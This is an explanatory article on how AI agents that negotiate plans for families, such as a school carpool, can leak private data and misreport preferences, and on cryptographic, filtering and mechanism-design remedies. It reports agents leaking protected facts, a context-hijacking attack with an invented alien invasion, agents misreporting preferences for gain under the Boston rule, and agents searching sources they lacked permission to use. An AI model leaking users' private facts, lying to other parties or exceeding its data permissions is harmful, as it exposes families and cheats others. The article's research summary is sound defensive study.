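The prompt also affected leakage. Telling agents to consider the sender, the recipient and the task before including any personal fact cut leakage by about 61% on average and hardly changed how many needed facts they shared. Stressing that the task must succeed and that agents must share every necessary fact raised leakage by 39%, even though the prompt also included an instruction not to share anything unnecessary or private. A user who tells an agent to "do whatever it takes" to get a booking may therefore unintentionally make it reveal more private information.

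### Everyday details leak more than card numbers

More recent models still have the problem. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) released AgentCIScope in October, a set of 936 tasks in which an agent works for one user across applications such as email, calendars and booking sites. The agents received no list of what was private. In 32.5% of tasks with Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, at least one protected fact reached someone who shouldn't have had it. The rate was 36.9% for GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw and 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent kit. All 12 agent set-ups completed more than 93% of the tasks.

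These rates come from hard cases. Guo and colleagues wrote instructions that tempted agents to leak, for example by asking for a message that would make sense on its own, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. The differences between types of information are more informative than the overall rates. On average, agents leaked 84.7% of protected personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, but only 17.1% of credit card details. They also protected medical information comparatively well, and they leaked most often from calendars.

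A personal agent that makes plans with other families works mostly with preferences, bookings and calendars. It may be cautious with the word "dialysis" but not with "the Brandts are away from the 12th to the 19th", even though that reveals when their house will be empty.

### Why CalBench saw no leaked reasons

Zou and colleagues gave most calendar entries a private description, and some were very sensitive, such as an intake session at an eating disorder clinic. They saw no agent reveal a private description in the 90 main tasks. Their earlier set of same-model games included a condition in which one agent probed the others for information. Even there, only 35 of 36,858 messages (about one in a thousand) revealed a description. The table compares the tests.

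| Test | What the task needed | What the prompt forbade | What counted as a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Which slots are possible and how hard they are to clear | Appointment details to outsiders, and cost figures | Revealing the private description |
| Wang and Jiang | A plan that suits the user's health, budget and so on | At first nothing for most agents, then listed facts | A statement or a hint |
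| Juneja and colleagues | A deal shaped by private facts | Nothing, or listed facts | A statement or a hint |
| Priyanshu and colleagues | Only taking part in a social network | Nothing, or private information in general | Any detail in ten private categories |
| Sharma and colleagues | Personal facts suited to the recipient's role | Nothing, inappropriate flows, or unnecessary and private facts | A full statement of an inappropriate fact |

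In CalBench, an agent can easily keep reasons private, because it can tell the others that slot 4 would be hard to clear, which could be true for many reasons. But in one of Wang and Jiang's scenarios, Alice has high blood pressure, can spend only $25 on dinner because of student loans, and must leave by nine to take medication. Her agent needs to find a cheap, low-salt, early dinner, and anyone who hears all three requirements may start to guess why. Wang and Jiang found that agents often let others infer private facts in this way, even when given the fullest instructions.

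The definitions also differ. CalBench counts only descriptions that an agent revealed, so a remark that Tuesdays are never possible wouldn't count, even if it led someone to suspect regular medical treatment. Under a similarly narrow definition, the *MAGPIE* rates with disclosure forbidden would drop from 25–56% to 5–10.5%, which is still far above zero.

CalBench's prompt restricted what agents could share in every run, so its results can't separate the effect of the ban from that of the task. The ban alone probably doesn't explain the results, since a similar ban made only a modest difference in MAGPIE. More likely, CalBench's agents had no use for the private reasons and could say everything they needed in slot numbers. Running the same tasks without the ban would test this.

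Choosing a pick-up time is similar to the tasks in CalBench, and an agent should be able to do it without mentioning the dialysis. Planning a weekend away is more like Alice's dinner, because the families would have to agree on meals, costs and how far everyone can walk, and each useful answer could be a clue to something private.

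## Can a plan be settled without handing over the private data?

Telling an agent to be discreet still leaves every disclosure to the model's judgment, and the tests of such instructions had mixed results. The safeguards in this table instead limit what an agent can reveal.

| Safeguard | What it hides | From whom | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | Facts the task doesn't need | The negotiating agent, and so everyone it talks to | Missing facts and more questions for the user |
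| Message screening | Facts a message shouldn't contain | Agents that receive the message | Some messages lose facts the task needed |
| Cryptography | Everything but the result | All the other agents | Extra computing, and a formula fixed in advance |
| Secure hardware | Everything but the result | The other families and the machine's owner | Trust in the chip and the program |

### A filter that goes first

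*Data minimisation* means giving an agent only the data its task requires. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) splits the work between two language models. The first reads the user's request and all the user's data, then selects what the task requires. The second talks to outsiders and receives only that selection. For the planning evening, Brandt's first model could pass on that Tuesday is impossible without disclosing the dialysis.

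The filter finishes before any outsider has said anything, so an outsider can't influence it. This protects against context hijacking, where someone invents a situation that would make a disclosure seem right. In one example, an agent booking a restaurant table is told that aliens have invaded and will attack unless it reveals its user's age. A single question of this kind reduced the share of private data protected by an ordinary Gemini Ultra agent from 94% to 45%. With the filter in place, the share was 97%.

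The filter may hold back something that turns out to matter. If Costa's agent suggests Tuesday at nine, Brandt's agent won't know whether the dialysis will be over by then. AirGapAgent asks the user in such cases, which protects the secret but interrupts a parent. Its tests used invented profiles with 26 fields, and each exchange was one question and one answer, so they are weak evidence about a long negotiation in which every new offer can change what the agent needs. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes working out what data a request in ordinary language requires as a remaining challenge. Agents that lack a fact may also look for it in sources they have no permission to use, as *GapLeak* (2026) found with web agents.

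Later designs put filters in more places. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) also converts incoming messages into a fixed format with a closed vocabulary, so a message should not be able to claim, for example, that aliens are invading. *ToolMinimize* (2026) checks each tool call, such as a booking request, just before it runs.

*Judging Before Propagation* (Wu, Delattre and Cao, 2026) addresses two risks that a check on a single message can miss. Several harmless facts can together reveal a private one, and a recipient can pass a fact on. In the earlier example, the Costa parent who drives the Brandt parent home is allowed to know about the dialysis, but Ames is not. The paper's system uses a map of which agents will pass information to which. It can withhold the fact from Costa's agent, or share it with that agent and remove it from messages to Ames's agent. In 144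 invented cases, this cut unauthorised disclosures by 86% to 94%, compared with checks that considered only each recipient and what it had already received. Accuracy on the task fell by 4% to 6%. But the system has to control every message between the agents, and three families using three different products have nobody who could run it.

### Screening messages between agents

A screen checks an agent's message before another agent receives it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) studied pairs of agents in which a coordinator hands work to a helper. It tested five models, all now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Messages between the agents contained private data that the task didn't require in 68.8% of runs, compared with 27.2% for the final output. Filtering the final output had no effect on the messages.

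The researchers then built a prototype that masked forbidden facts in messages and shared memory. In 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task success also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly where one agent legitimately needed something from the other.

That is a small drawback, but the prototype relied on a list that a family's product wouldn't have. For each scenario, experts had agreed beforehand on which facts the task required, typically three out of 29, and the screen only had to enforce that list. A screen also has to recognise private information when it is reworded. About 82% of the leaks in the study were paraphrases, such as saying that a patient is being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnostic code, and software that searches for fixed patterns misses most of these.

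Both agents in each pair belonged to the same system. For the carpool, each family's product would have to screen its own outgoing messages, but it could at least do so without the other families' agreement.

### Three lists of free evenings

Filters and screens still let the other agents read whatever gets through. Cryptography can let agents use a fact that none of the others can read. Suppose the families need another planning evening and have these evenings free:

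- Ames: Monday, Tuesday, Thursday
- Brandt: Monday, Wednesday, Thursday
- Costa: Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday

*Private set intersection* finds the items that several lists have in common without showing anyone the lists. Each agent replaces each evening on its list with a standard code, then locks the code with a secret number of its own. Without the secret numbers, Ames's agent could work out the codes for all seven evenings and look for matches.

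In one common method, Thursday becomes a number *t*, and an agent locks it by raising it to a secret power and keeping the remainder after division by a large prime number. With numbers that big, nobody can feasibly work back to the secret. Each list goes round all three agents, and each agent adds its lock to every item and shuffles the list. If the secret powers are *a*, *b* and *c*, Thursday ends up as

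((*t*ᵃ)ᵇ)ᶜ = *t*ᵃᵇᶜ

on every list, because the order of the locks makes no difference. The agents look for a code that appears on all three lists, then remove their locks from that code alone and find Thursday.

This simple version still reveals how many evenings each pair of lists shares. From that, Ames's agent can work out that Monday suits one of the other families and Tuesday suits the other, but not which is which, so it can't tell whether Tuesday suits Brandt. More elaborate versions hide the overlaps too.

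*Secure multi-party computation* is more general because it lets agents calculate any agreed formula from their private inputs and learn only the result. One way is to split each input into random pieces. For Monday, an agent starts with 0 if its family is free or 1 if the family is busy. It splits that number into three pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two agents. The agents use only the last two digits of any total, so they treat 100 as 0 and 101 as 1.

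| Monday | Piece held by Ames | Piece held by Brandt | Piece held by Costa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames is free | 31 | 45 | 24 | 100, or 0 |
| Brandt is free | 70 | 12 | 18 | 100, or 0 |
| Costa is busy | 5 | 64 | 32 | 101, or 1 |
| Sum each agent announces | 6 | 21 | 74 | 101, or 1 |

The announced sums show that one family is busy on Monday. Ames's agent has received a 70 and a 5, which are random numbers on their own, so it can't tell whether the busy family is Brandt or Costa.

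Even that total reveals more than the families need to know. A full protocol keeps calculating on the pieces and reveals only a suitable evening. It could also add up the carpool's dollar columns, compare the totals and output only "5:00", without any agent seeing the $17. But all three families' products would have to support the same protocol, and the parties would have to fix the formula in advance. A fixed formula suits a pick-up time better than a weekend away, where the agents may not know which questions matter until they have talked.

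### Encryption outside the agent's control

An agent can also fetch or send the wrong data by mistake. *AgentCrypt*, a paper from J.P. Morgan's AI research group (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, December 2025), assumes that this will happen and puts the encryption in a fixed program that the model can't override. In the paper's example, an agent needs Aron's salary for his manager, Alice, but fetches Aaron's. The program has locked Aaron's record with a key that only Aaron's manager holds, so Alice gets a file she can't read.

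In tests on 914 scenarios, the agents reasoned correctly at least 84% of the time, and no private data reached anyone unauthorised. The privacy result follows from the design, because an agent that makes a mistake still can't produce a key to the data. This protection covers only data that someone has labelled with the right access rule, which few families do with their calendars.

By default, AgentCrypt also lets people read the result of a calculation only if they are allowed to see every input, because a result can reveal private inputs. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. Without this rule, she could learn whether Charlie earns more than $100,000 by asking for her own salary if he does and Bob's if he doesn't.

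That rule is too strict for the carpool. The choice of 5:00 depends on three private columns, and no family is entitled to see all three, so nobody could read the pick-up time. AgentCrypt allows approved tools to have looser rules for their results, and a carpool tool would need a rule that shows the time to everybody. In the standard version, the agent doing the calculation works with unencrypted data. Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation without decrypting the data, would prevent this but requires more computing.

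### A neutral program that forgets

The families could instead give their columns to a neutral program that picks a time, returns only that and deletes the rest. Normally, they would have to trust whoever ran the program. *Secure hardware* reduces the need for trust by running it in a sealed part of a processor, designed to hide the data even from the machine's owner. The hardware can also produce signed evidence of which program is running. In principle, that program could be a language model, so a family could explain its reasons in ordinary words.

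*Scaling Trust* (2026), the plan for a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), compares secure hardware with advanced cryptography. Secure hardware is already practical but gives weaker guarantees. Advanced cryptography is still impractical for many uses, though it can work today if the calculation is light or the stakes are high enough to justify it. A carpool has low stakes and needs little arithmetic, so either approach could probably work.

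Deletion is harder to check than secrecy, because evidence that a program ran doesn't rule out copies elsewhere. ARIA wants agents to be able to agree on what data each side may keep and for how long, and to prove cryptographically that they complied. Its example is a borrower who can be certain that a lender no longer has their financial history.

One aim of a nearly £50 million ARIA programme is to let people's agents settle plans without handing over private data. The agents would negotiate and check one another's claims directly instead of through a platform that sees everything. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the first teams are working on secure-hardware environments for agents and the automatic design of protocols, among other things. ARIA's *Arena* describes a physical site in Britain, due to open in early 2027, where agents will run small businesses while rival teams are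 rewarded for exposing their weaknesses. One challenge under consideration would give agents points for finding what their private data have in common and deduct points if any of them learned more. The best strategy is private set intersection, but the agents would not be told this. The programme has yet to show how well any of this works.

### What the pick-up time gives away

The agents have to announce a time, however well they hide their columns. Suppose a secure program picks the time with the highest total each week. Brandt's and Costa's values stay as in the original table. Ames always values 5:00 at $6, but Ames's value for 4:30 changes with a parent's shifts. Ames's agent sees only its own column and the chosen time.

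| Week | Value of 4:30 to Ames | Chosen time | What Ames's agent can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | 5:00 | Brandt and Costa together value 5:00 at least $6 more than 4:30 |
| 2 | $14 | 5:00 | The difference is at least $8 |
| 3 | $16 | 4:30 | The difference is at most $10 |
| 4, Costa away | $12 | 5:00 | Brandt's share of the difference is at least $6, so Costa's is at most $4 |

In the first week, Ames preferred 4:30 by $6, so 5:00 could win only if the other two families together preferred it by at least $6. Each later week narrows the range of possible values for their combined preference. The true value is $9, with $7 from Brandt and $2 from Costa. Ames's agent has come close to these figures without breaking any encryption or receiving any private numbers. Real preferences shift from week to week, which would make the estimates less accurate, but an agent could also improve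 them by deliberately varying its reports.

Calendars can reveal private information in the same way. If a weekly meeting never falls on a Tuesday, and Ames and Costa tell each other they are free on Tuesdays, they can conclude that Brandt has a standing commitment that day.

A program could hide such patterns by sometimes picking a time at random. But 5:00 is only $3 better than 4:30 in the original table, so enough randomness to hide a $9 difference would often give the families a worse time. Choosing one time for the whole term would reveal less than choosing a new one every week, and would work just as well if the families' needs are steady.

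### Secret inputs can still be false

Secure computation gives the right answer for the numbers it receives, whether or not they are true. If Ames's agent reports $16 for 4:30 instead of $12, the program will pick 4:30.

Kleppmann (2026) acknowledges in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* that cryptography alone only proves relationships between numbers. The centre wants to start from records that somebody else vouches for, such as bank transactions, signed emails and certificates. A *zero-knowledge proof* can then show that a claim follows from those records without revealing them. For example, a steel company might prove that it bought green hydrogen and no coke while keeping its accounts private.

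In the same way, Brandt's agent might use a signed email from the clinic to prove that the family has an appointment on Tuesday without revealing what it is for. Few people would demand such proof from a neighbour, and it would work only for facts that leave a record. Nobody outside the Ames family can vouch that 4:30 is worth $12 to them rather than $16. Secrecy also makes the exaggeration harder to catch, because the other agents never see the number.

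## Can the rules make honest reporting the best policy?

Suppose a program picks the carpool time with the highest reported total. If Ames's agent reports $20 for 4:30 instead of $12, the total for 4:30 rises to $22 and beats the $17 for 5:00. Ames gains $6 from the lie, while Brandt loses $7 and Costa loses $2.

A cap on the figures wouldn't prevent this. Ames's agent could report the true $12 for 4:30 and claim that 5:00 is worth nothing. The totals would then be $14, $11 and $13, and 4:30 would win again. If Costa's agent exaggerates too, the totals become a poor guide to what anyone wants.

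The families would do better with a *strategy-proof* mechanism, under which no party can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Ames's agent could then report its column as it is, without guessing what the other agents will do.

### Three options are enough to cause trouble

Without payments, a strategy-proof rule can use a family's ranking of the times but must ignore how strongly the family feels. If a rule picks 5:00 when Ames reports $12 for 4:30, but picks 4:30 when Ames reports $20, Ames will always report $20, because it prefers 4:30 whether its true value is $12 or $20. The same argument applies to any two reports that rank the times the same way but lead to different results.

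Rankings don't solve the problem either. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this separately, in papers published in 1973 and 1975. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers every rule that picks one option without using chance, provided that at least three options can win and that people may rank them in any order. The only strategy-proof rules of this kind are dictatorships, in which one person always gets their favourite. (With two options, a simple majority vote is strategy-proof.)

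A choice of dinner shows where the difficulty comes from.

| | Ames | Brandt | Costa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Pizza | Curry | Sushi |
| Second choice | Curry | Sushi | Pizza |
| Third choice | Sushi | Pizza | Curry |

Suppose the rule picks any dish that two families rank first. No dish qualifies here, so the rule needs another way to choose. If it picks pizza, Brandt gets its last choice. Brandt's agent can get sushi, which Brandt prefers to pizza, by claiming that sushi is Brandt's favourite, because sushi then has two first places. In the same way, Costa's agent can get pizza if the rule picks curry, and Ames's agent can get curry if it picks sushi. Every choice therefore gives some family a reason to lie. The theorem shows that dropping the majority requirement doesn't help unless the families let one of them decide everything.

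The theorem doesn't imply that lying always helps, or that a useful lie is easy to find. Lecture notes by Meir (2016), *Manipulation and Strategic Voting*, list "complexity barriers" among the ways to achieve truthfulness in voting, on the idea that people will not manipulate a rule if finding a useful lie takes too much computing. This probably protects less against an AI agent than against a busy parent, and it offers no protection when there are only three families and three times.

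One solution is for the families to draw lots and let the winner pick the time. Nobody then gains by naming anything but their true favourite. But the carpool would be equally likely to get each of the three times, so the average total would be about $14.67 instead of $17.

### Picking the middle favourite

The theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order. But pick-up times run from early to late, and each carpool family likes a time less the further it is from their favourite. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*, and Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that rules based on the median are strategy-proof for them.

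Each agent names its family's favourite time, and the rule picks the middle one. The favourites are 4:30, 5:00 and 5:30, so the carpool is at 5:00. Ames would like an earlier time, but its vote is already earlier than the middle one, so naming an even earlier time would change nothing. Its agent can change the result only by naming 5:30. The votes would then be 5:00, 5:30 and 5:30, and the carpool would be at 5:30, which Ames values at nothing. Brandt already has its favourite, and Costa is in the same position as Ames, except that it would like a later time. If the number of families is even, the rule can add a fixed vote so that there is always a middle one.

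The median rule also needs very little information, because each family reveals its preferred time but no dollar values. But it can't account for strong needs. If 4:30 really were worth $20 to Ames, the median would still be 5:00, and the group would get $5 less than it could.

Full calendars often break the single-peaked pattern. In the earlier search for a planning evening, Brandt's best evening was Wednesday, Tuesday was impossible, and Monday was possible but hard to clear, so moving earlier from Wednesday makes things worse for Brandt and then better. If Ames named Monday and Costa named Tuesday, the median would be Tuesday, which Brandt cannot make. For a weekend away with ten yes-or-no choices, the possible plans don't fall along a single line on which to find a middle.

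### Charging for the effect on others

The other main escape is to let money change hands. The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* mechanism (VCG), named after three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973, picks the plan with the highest reported total. It then charges each family for the difference its report makes to everyone else:

payment = the others' best possible total without this family − the others' total under the chosen plan

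Without Ames, the best time for Brandt and Costa would be 5:30, which is worth $13 to them. At 5:00 they get $11, so Ames pays the $2 difference. The table shows the same calculation for every family.

| Family | Others' best total without it | Others' total at 5:00 | Payment | Value of 5:00 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | $13 (at 5:30) | $11 | $2 | $6 | $4 |
| Brandt | $14 (at 4:30) | $10 | $4 | $7 | $3 |
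| Costa | $13 (at 5:00) | $13 | $0 | $4 | $4 |

Costa pays nothing because Ames and Brandt would have chosen 5:00 without Costa. Brandt pays the most because Ames and Costa would have chosen 4:30 without Brandt.

Suppose Ames's agent reports $20 for 4:30. The program picks 4:30, which is worth $2 in total to Brandt and Costa instead of $13, so Ames pays the $11 difference. The time is worth $12 to Ames, which leaves a gain of $1, compared with $4 if the agent had reported honestly.

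This works for any lie. Subtracting the payment from Ames's value gives

Ames's net gain = Ames's true value + the others' reported values − $13.

Ames's report can't change the $13, which depends only on the other two columns. Ames therefore wants the plan with the highest sum of its own true value and the others' reported values. The program looks for the plan with the highest reported total, so if Ames reports honestly, the program looks for the plan Ames wants. This holds even if Brandt and Costa are lying, although two families that coordinate their lies can sometimes gain together.

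VCG also changes who bears the cost of an honest mistake. In the earlier example, Ames's agent overestimated the value of 4:30 to Ames by $4, which left Ames better off at the others' expense. Under VCG, the same mistake would cost Ames $3, so each family has a reason to make sure its agent understands what the family wants.

### Six dollars with nowhere to go

Returning the three families' combined $6 payment in equal shares of $2 would let Ames's agent profit by falsely reporting $14 for 4:30. The total for 4:30 would rise to $16, still below the $17 for 5:00, so the carpool would stay at 5:00 and Ames would still pay $2. But Brandt's payment would rise from $4 to $6 and Costa's from nothing to $1, bringing the total to $9. Each family would then get back $3 instead of $2, so Ames would gain $1 from the false report.

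A rebate keeps honest reporting the best policy only if a family's report can't affect its own share. Some schemes return part of the money this way, but economists have proved that, in general, no strategy-proof mechanism can always pick the best plan and return every dollar. The families could give the rest to charity or to someone outside the carpool, but they would then get less than the full $17 of benefit.

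Many families would also find the payments strange. Brandt would owe $4 for a lift with its neighbours only because it had changed their decision. And the rule treats willingness to pay as a measure of need, which favours families that can easily spare the money.

Finally, VCG needs every family's full column, which has three numbers when there are three times to choose from but 1,024 for the weekend away, one for each possible plan. A secure computation could keep the columns hidden and output only the time and the payments, but the payments would still reveal something. Ames could work out from its $2 charge that some other time is worth $2 more than 5:00 to Brandt and Costa together.

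### Schedulers that pay in points

Researchers have tried for decades to build these ideas into scheduling software. Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein applied Clarke's version of the payment to meetings in 1994, in a paper on a "non-manipulable" scheduling system. Elisabeth Crawford and Manuela Veloso later extended this approach to cover availability and how much a user values having particular people present.

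Payments of this kind normally require a central program that every agent trusts. In *A Faithful Mechanism for Incremental Multi-Agent Agreement Problems*, Farhadi and Jennings (2021) try to do without one using DSM, the protocol in which one agent offers a batch of times and the others score them. Without a central program, honest scores are not enough, because the agent that collects them could ignore them. Farhadi and Jennings therefore want the mechanism to be *faithful*, meaning that agents have a reason to follow every rule, including those for doing calculations and passing on messages.

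DSM uses "convenience points" instead of money. They have no value outside the system, but an agent can spend them to influence later meetings. Agents give scores from 0 (impossible) to 11 (completely satisfactory). Giving a 0 or an 11 requires no points. Any other score requires 11 minus the score, so a 2 requires nine points.

Suppose Ames's agent offers Monday and Wednesday. Brandt's agent gives Monday a 2 and Costa's gives it a 5, and both give Wednesday 11. For their Monday scores, Brandt's agent gives up nine points and Costa's gives up six. Ames's agent collects these 15 points once it settles on an evening. If it picks Wednesday, it keeps them all. If it picks Monday, it has to compensate both families. DSM sets the compensation so that agents expect to break even on their scores. If the two evenings were equally likely to be picked, Ames's agent would have to give Brandt 18 points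 and Costa 12 for choosing Monday. It would finish 15 points down, even though Monday is free in the Ames calendar.

An agent might give low scores to collect more compensation. DSM discourages this by charging more for low scores and by raising the compensation for agents that are generally flexible. It also uses only the relative values of an agent's scores, so an agent gains nothing by lowering its score for every possible evening by the same amount.

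In Farhadi and Jennings's model, an agent's benefit from a meeting is the value of the chosen time, minus a penalty for each round of messages and a penalty for what others learn about its calendar. The privacy penalty can depend on who learns the information. For example, an employee may want to hide a busy Thursday from the boss but not from colleagues. Farhadi and Jennings prove that, under their assumptions, an agent with these penalties still does best by following the rules.

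One of those assumptions is that failing to reach an agreement is infinitely bad. This matters because an agent can call an evening "impossible" without penalty. If failing to agree would be a disaster, the agent won't risk ruling out an evening it could make. But a family that could do without the planning meeting might well claim that Wednesday is impossible and wait for something better. The points also lose their value when no more meetings are coming, so they suit a weekly carpool better than a single holiday. DSM further assumes that each agent has a good idea of how full the other calendars are.

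Zou and colleagues ran DSM in CalBench as a fixed program whose agents always obeyed the rules. The results show how well the protocol finds slots, but they don't test whether a self-interested agent would cheat.

### What people do in Doodle polls

People already adjust what they say about their availability. Zou, Meir and Parkes (2015), in *Strategic Voting Behavior in Doodle Polls*, analysed more than 350,000 polls that Americans created on the scheduling site Doodle in the summer of 2011. Most of these polls were open, meaning people could see earlier answers, but 7,390 were hidden. On average, people marked 53% of the slots as possible in open polls and 39% in hidden ones.

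The extra approvals went to very popular slots and very unpopular ones. Zou, Meir and Parkes looked at people who answered eleventh and approved a slot that all ten earlier people could make. The table shows how often these eleventh people also approved other slots.

| Earlier approvals of the other slot | Open polls | Hidden polls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 8% | 5% |
| 1 of 10 | 20% | 9% |
| 5 of 10 | 51% | 66% |
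| 9 of 10 | 76% | 76% |

Approving an inconvenient slot that is popular may simply be helpful. Approving one that nobody else wants makes a person look flexible at little risk, because it will almost certainly lose. Approving one with middling support is riskier, since one more vote might make it win. A model in which people approve inconvenient slots only when those slots are very popular or very unpopular reproduced the pattern, while two standard explanations from voting theory did not.

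These answers aren't necessarily lies. Voting theorists call an answer "sincere" if the person doesn't approve a slot while leaving out one they like better, and the answers in this model meet that definition. Organisers also choose which kind of poll to run, so open and hidden polls may cover different events, and nobody compared the answers with real calendars. The study is therefore better evidence that people tailor their answers to an audience than that they lie to get a better time. But an agent that copied its user's habits could tailor its answers too, and the other participants would have trouble telling real flexibility from politeness. Hiding answers until everyone has replied would remove the temptation, but would make it harder for people to converge on a popular slot.

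### Language models under honest rules

A strategy-proof rule makes honesty the best policy, but an agent still has to follow it. Most tests with language models use the simplest case of VCG, the sale of a single item. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so each bidder should bid what the item is worth to them.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran such an auction 30 times with each of two models. The winner's true value was $90 and the next bidder's was $65. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly $90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B bid $90 once, and its other bids fell between $75 and $100. The item still went to the right bidder in every auction, because any bid above $65 was enough to win. A smaller error could change the carpool's result, since 5:00 leads 4:30 by only $3. Both models are old and belong to the same family.

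*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) examines more closely why models get this wrong, using tests of four older models on items worth up to $49. The table shows how far the average bid fell below the true value, first with sealed bids and then in an auction where the price rises in steps and each bidder only decides whether to stay in.

| Model | Sealed bids | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
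| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $1.60 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4o | $3.30 | $0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $5.30 | $0.30 |

In many of their written plans, the models aimed to bid slightly below their true value to keep a profit. That makes sense when winners pay their own bid, but here it only makes losing more likely. GPT-4o bid a similar fraction of its value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

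The rising-price auction uses the same rule for who wins and what they pay, but it makes the safe choice easier to see. While the price is below the item's value to a bidder, staying in for another step can't lead to a loss, whatever the others do. Economists call such a format "obviously strategy-proof". A carpool program could similarly ask agents a series of simple questions instead of requiring a full column of values.

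The average error also fell, from $3.20 to $1.95, when the prompt explained that a bid decides whether you win and not what you pay. Asking the models to think about their opponents raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93, and telling them to be risk-averse raised it to $4.71. A user who tells their agent they are cautious might therefore get worse results from a rule that was already safe.

Newer models mostly don't have this problem. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bid within about three cents of the true value on average. But when Zhu and colleagues described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. Many of its plans used a strategy that would have been best in a different kind of auction. The two GPT-5 models weren't affected.

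*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes this point more generally, proving that honest reporting under VCG can fail for agents whose preferences change with the prompt. This is consistent with the argument for VCG, which assumes that each party has fixed values. The Ames family's values stay the same when the wording of their agent's instructions changes, so VCG still rewards an accurate report of them. But the new wording could lead the agent to report something else.

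Agents also behave differently when the rules do reward lying. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked five options, such as schools, for the person they represented. Each agent could see everyone's true preferences, which makes a useful lie easier to find.

Under *deferred acceptance*, schools accept students only provisionally at first, so a student loses nothing by listing their favorite school first. In the two settings that allow a comparison with people, agents ranked the schools honestly 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people in an earlier experiment. When students instead chose one after another in a random order, agents were honest 99% to 100% of the time, compared with 40% to 60% for people in other experiments.

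Under the *Boston* rule, schools fill places permanently in each round, so a student who fails to get a popular first choice may find the second choice already full. The agents often misreported under this rule, and those that did frequently got a better place, sometimes at another student's expense. An agent that can spot a profitable lie under the Boston rule could probably also spot Ames's when the program simply adds up reported values. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that markets of AI agents may need stricter guarantees than markets of people.

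However, agents did not always report honestly under strategy-proof rules. *Top trading cycles*, in which students in effect swap their priorities at different schools, is also strategy-proof, but Gemini was typically honest only 70% to 90% of the time when using it. The rule's steps are harder to follow, and Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the agents may have misunderstood them or tried to be too clever. GPT-5.2 was less honest when the same task involved job seekers and companies instead of students and schools.

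Even so, a fixed rule usually beat open conversation. Hoshino and colleagues called a result stable if no student and school would both rather have each other than what they got. Deferred acceptance produced a stable result at least 86% of the time in every setting. Agents that negotiated freely in randomly assigned pairs reached one at most 60% of the time, although they did better when they could choose whom to approach.

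All three experiments divided things between people, whereas the carpool families need one time for everybody. A direct test would give agents the carpool table under the median rule and under VCG, then check what they report.

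## How can driving turns and shared bills be divided fairly?

Once the families have a pick-up time, they need to decide who drives. Suppose a trip costs $4 in fuel and time if Ames drives, because the Ames house is at the far end of the route, and $6 if Brandt or Costa drives. Agents that minimise the cost of each trip will choose Ames every day. Over 30 school days, this costs $120, compared with $160 if each family drives ten times, but it leaves Ames with all the driving.

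*Carpooling in Social Networks* (Fiat, Karlin and colleagues, 2016) cites experiments in which graduate students strongly disliked ending up worse off than others, much more than they disliked ending up better off. A family that feels used may leave the carpool, which would cost everyone more than $40. But evening out burdens can also raise costs. *Efficiency, Fairness, and Stability in Non-Commercial Peer-to-Peer Ridesharing* (2021) shows that guaranteeing riders a minimum chance of a lift can, in contrived cases, multiply the lowest possible cost by any factor.

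A rule applied to each trip separately can't account for a burden that builds up over a term, so the agents need a running record of who has driven and paid. The unfairness score that Zou and colleagues used has the same limitation because it covers a single run of five meetings.

### Four days in the carpool

In 1983, Ronald Fagin and John Williams published a rule for dividing driving turns fairly, which they had developed in their own carpool. If *k* families ride on a given day, each owes 1/*k* of a trip. The family that drives gets credit for the whole trip, so its balance rises by 1 − 1/*k* and every other riding family's balance falls by 1/*k*. The riding family with the lowest balance drives. Families that stay at home keep their balance.

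| Day | Riders | Driver | Ames | Brandt | Costa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | Ames | +2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| 2 | Ames, Brandt | Brandt | +1/6 | +1/6 | −1/3 |
| 3 | Brandt, Costa | Costa | +1/6 | −1/3 | +1/6 |
| 4 | All three | Brandt | −1/6 | +1/3 | −1/6 |

Brandt drove twice but rode on all four days, so its fair share was 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3, or one and two-thirds trips. Ames and Costa are tied for the next turn. Agents can avoid fractions by counting in sixths, as *Fairness as a QoS Measure for Web Services* (2009) does in a more general form. The final balances are −1 for Ames, +2 for Brandt and −1 for Costa.

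The share of 1/*k* comes from imagining a hired driver who charges a fixed price per trip, which the day's riders split equally. Other carpools do it differently. Naor (2004), in *On Fairness in the Carpool Problem*, mentions one where each passenger pays the driver 1/(*k* − 1) of a trip, so that the driver rides free. Naor proved that 1/*k* is the only share that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the number of trips.
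- Families that ride on exactly the same days have the same share.
- A family that never rides owes nothing.
- A family's share for two terms together is the sum of its shares for each term.

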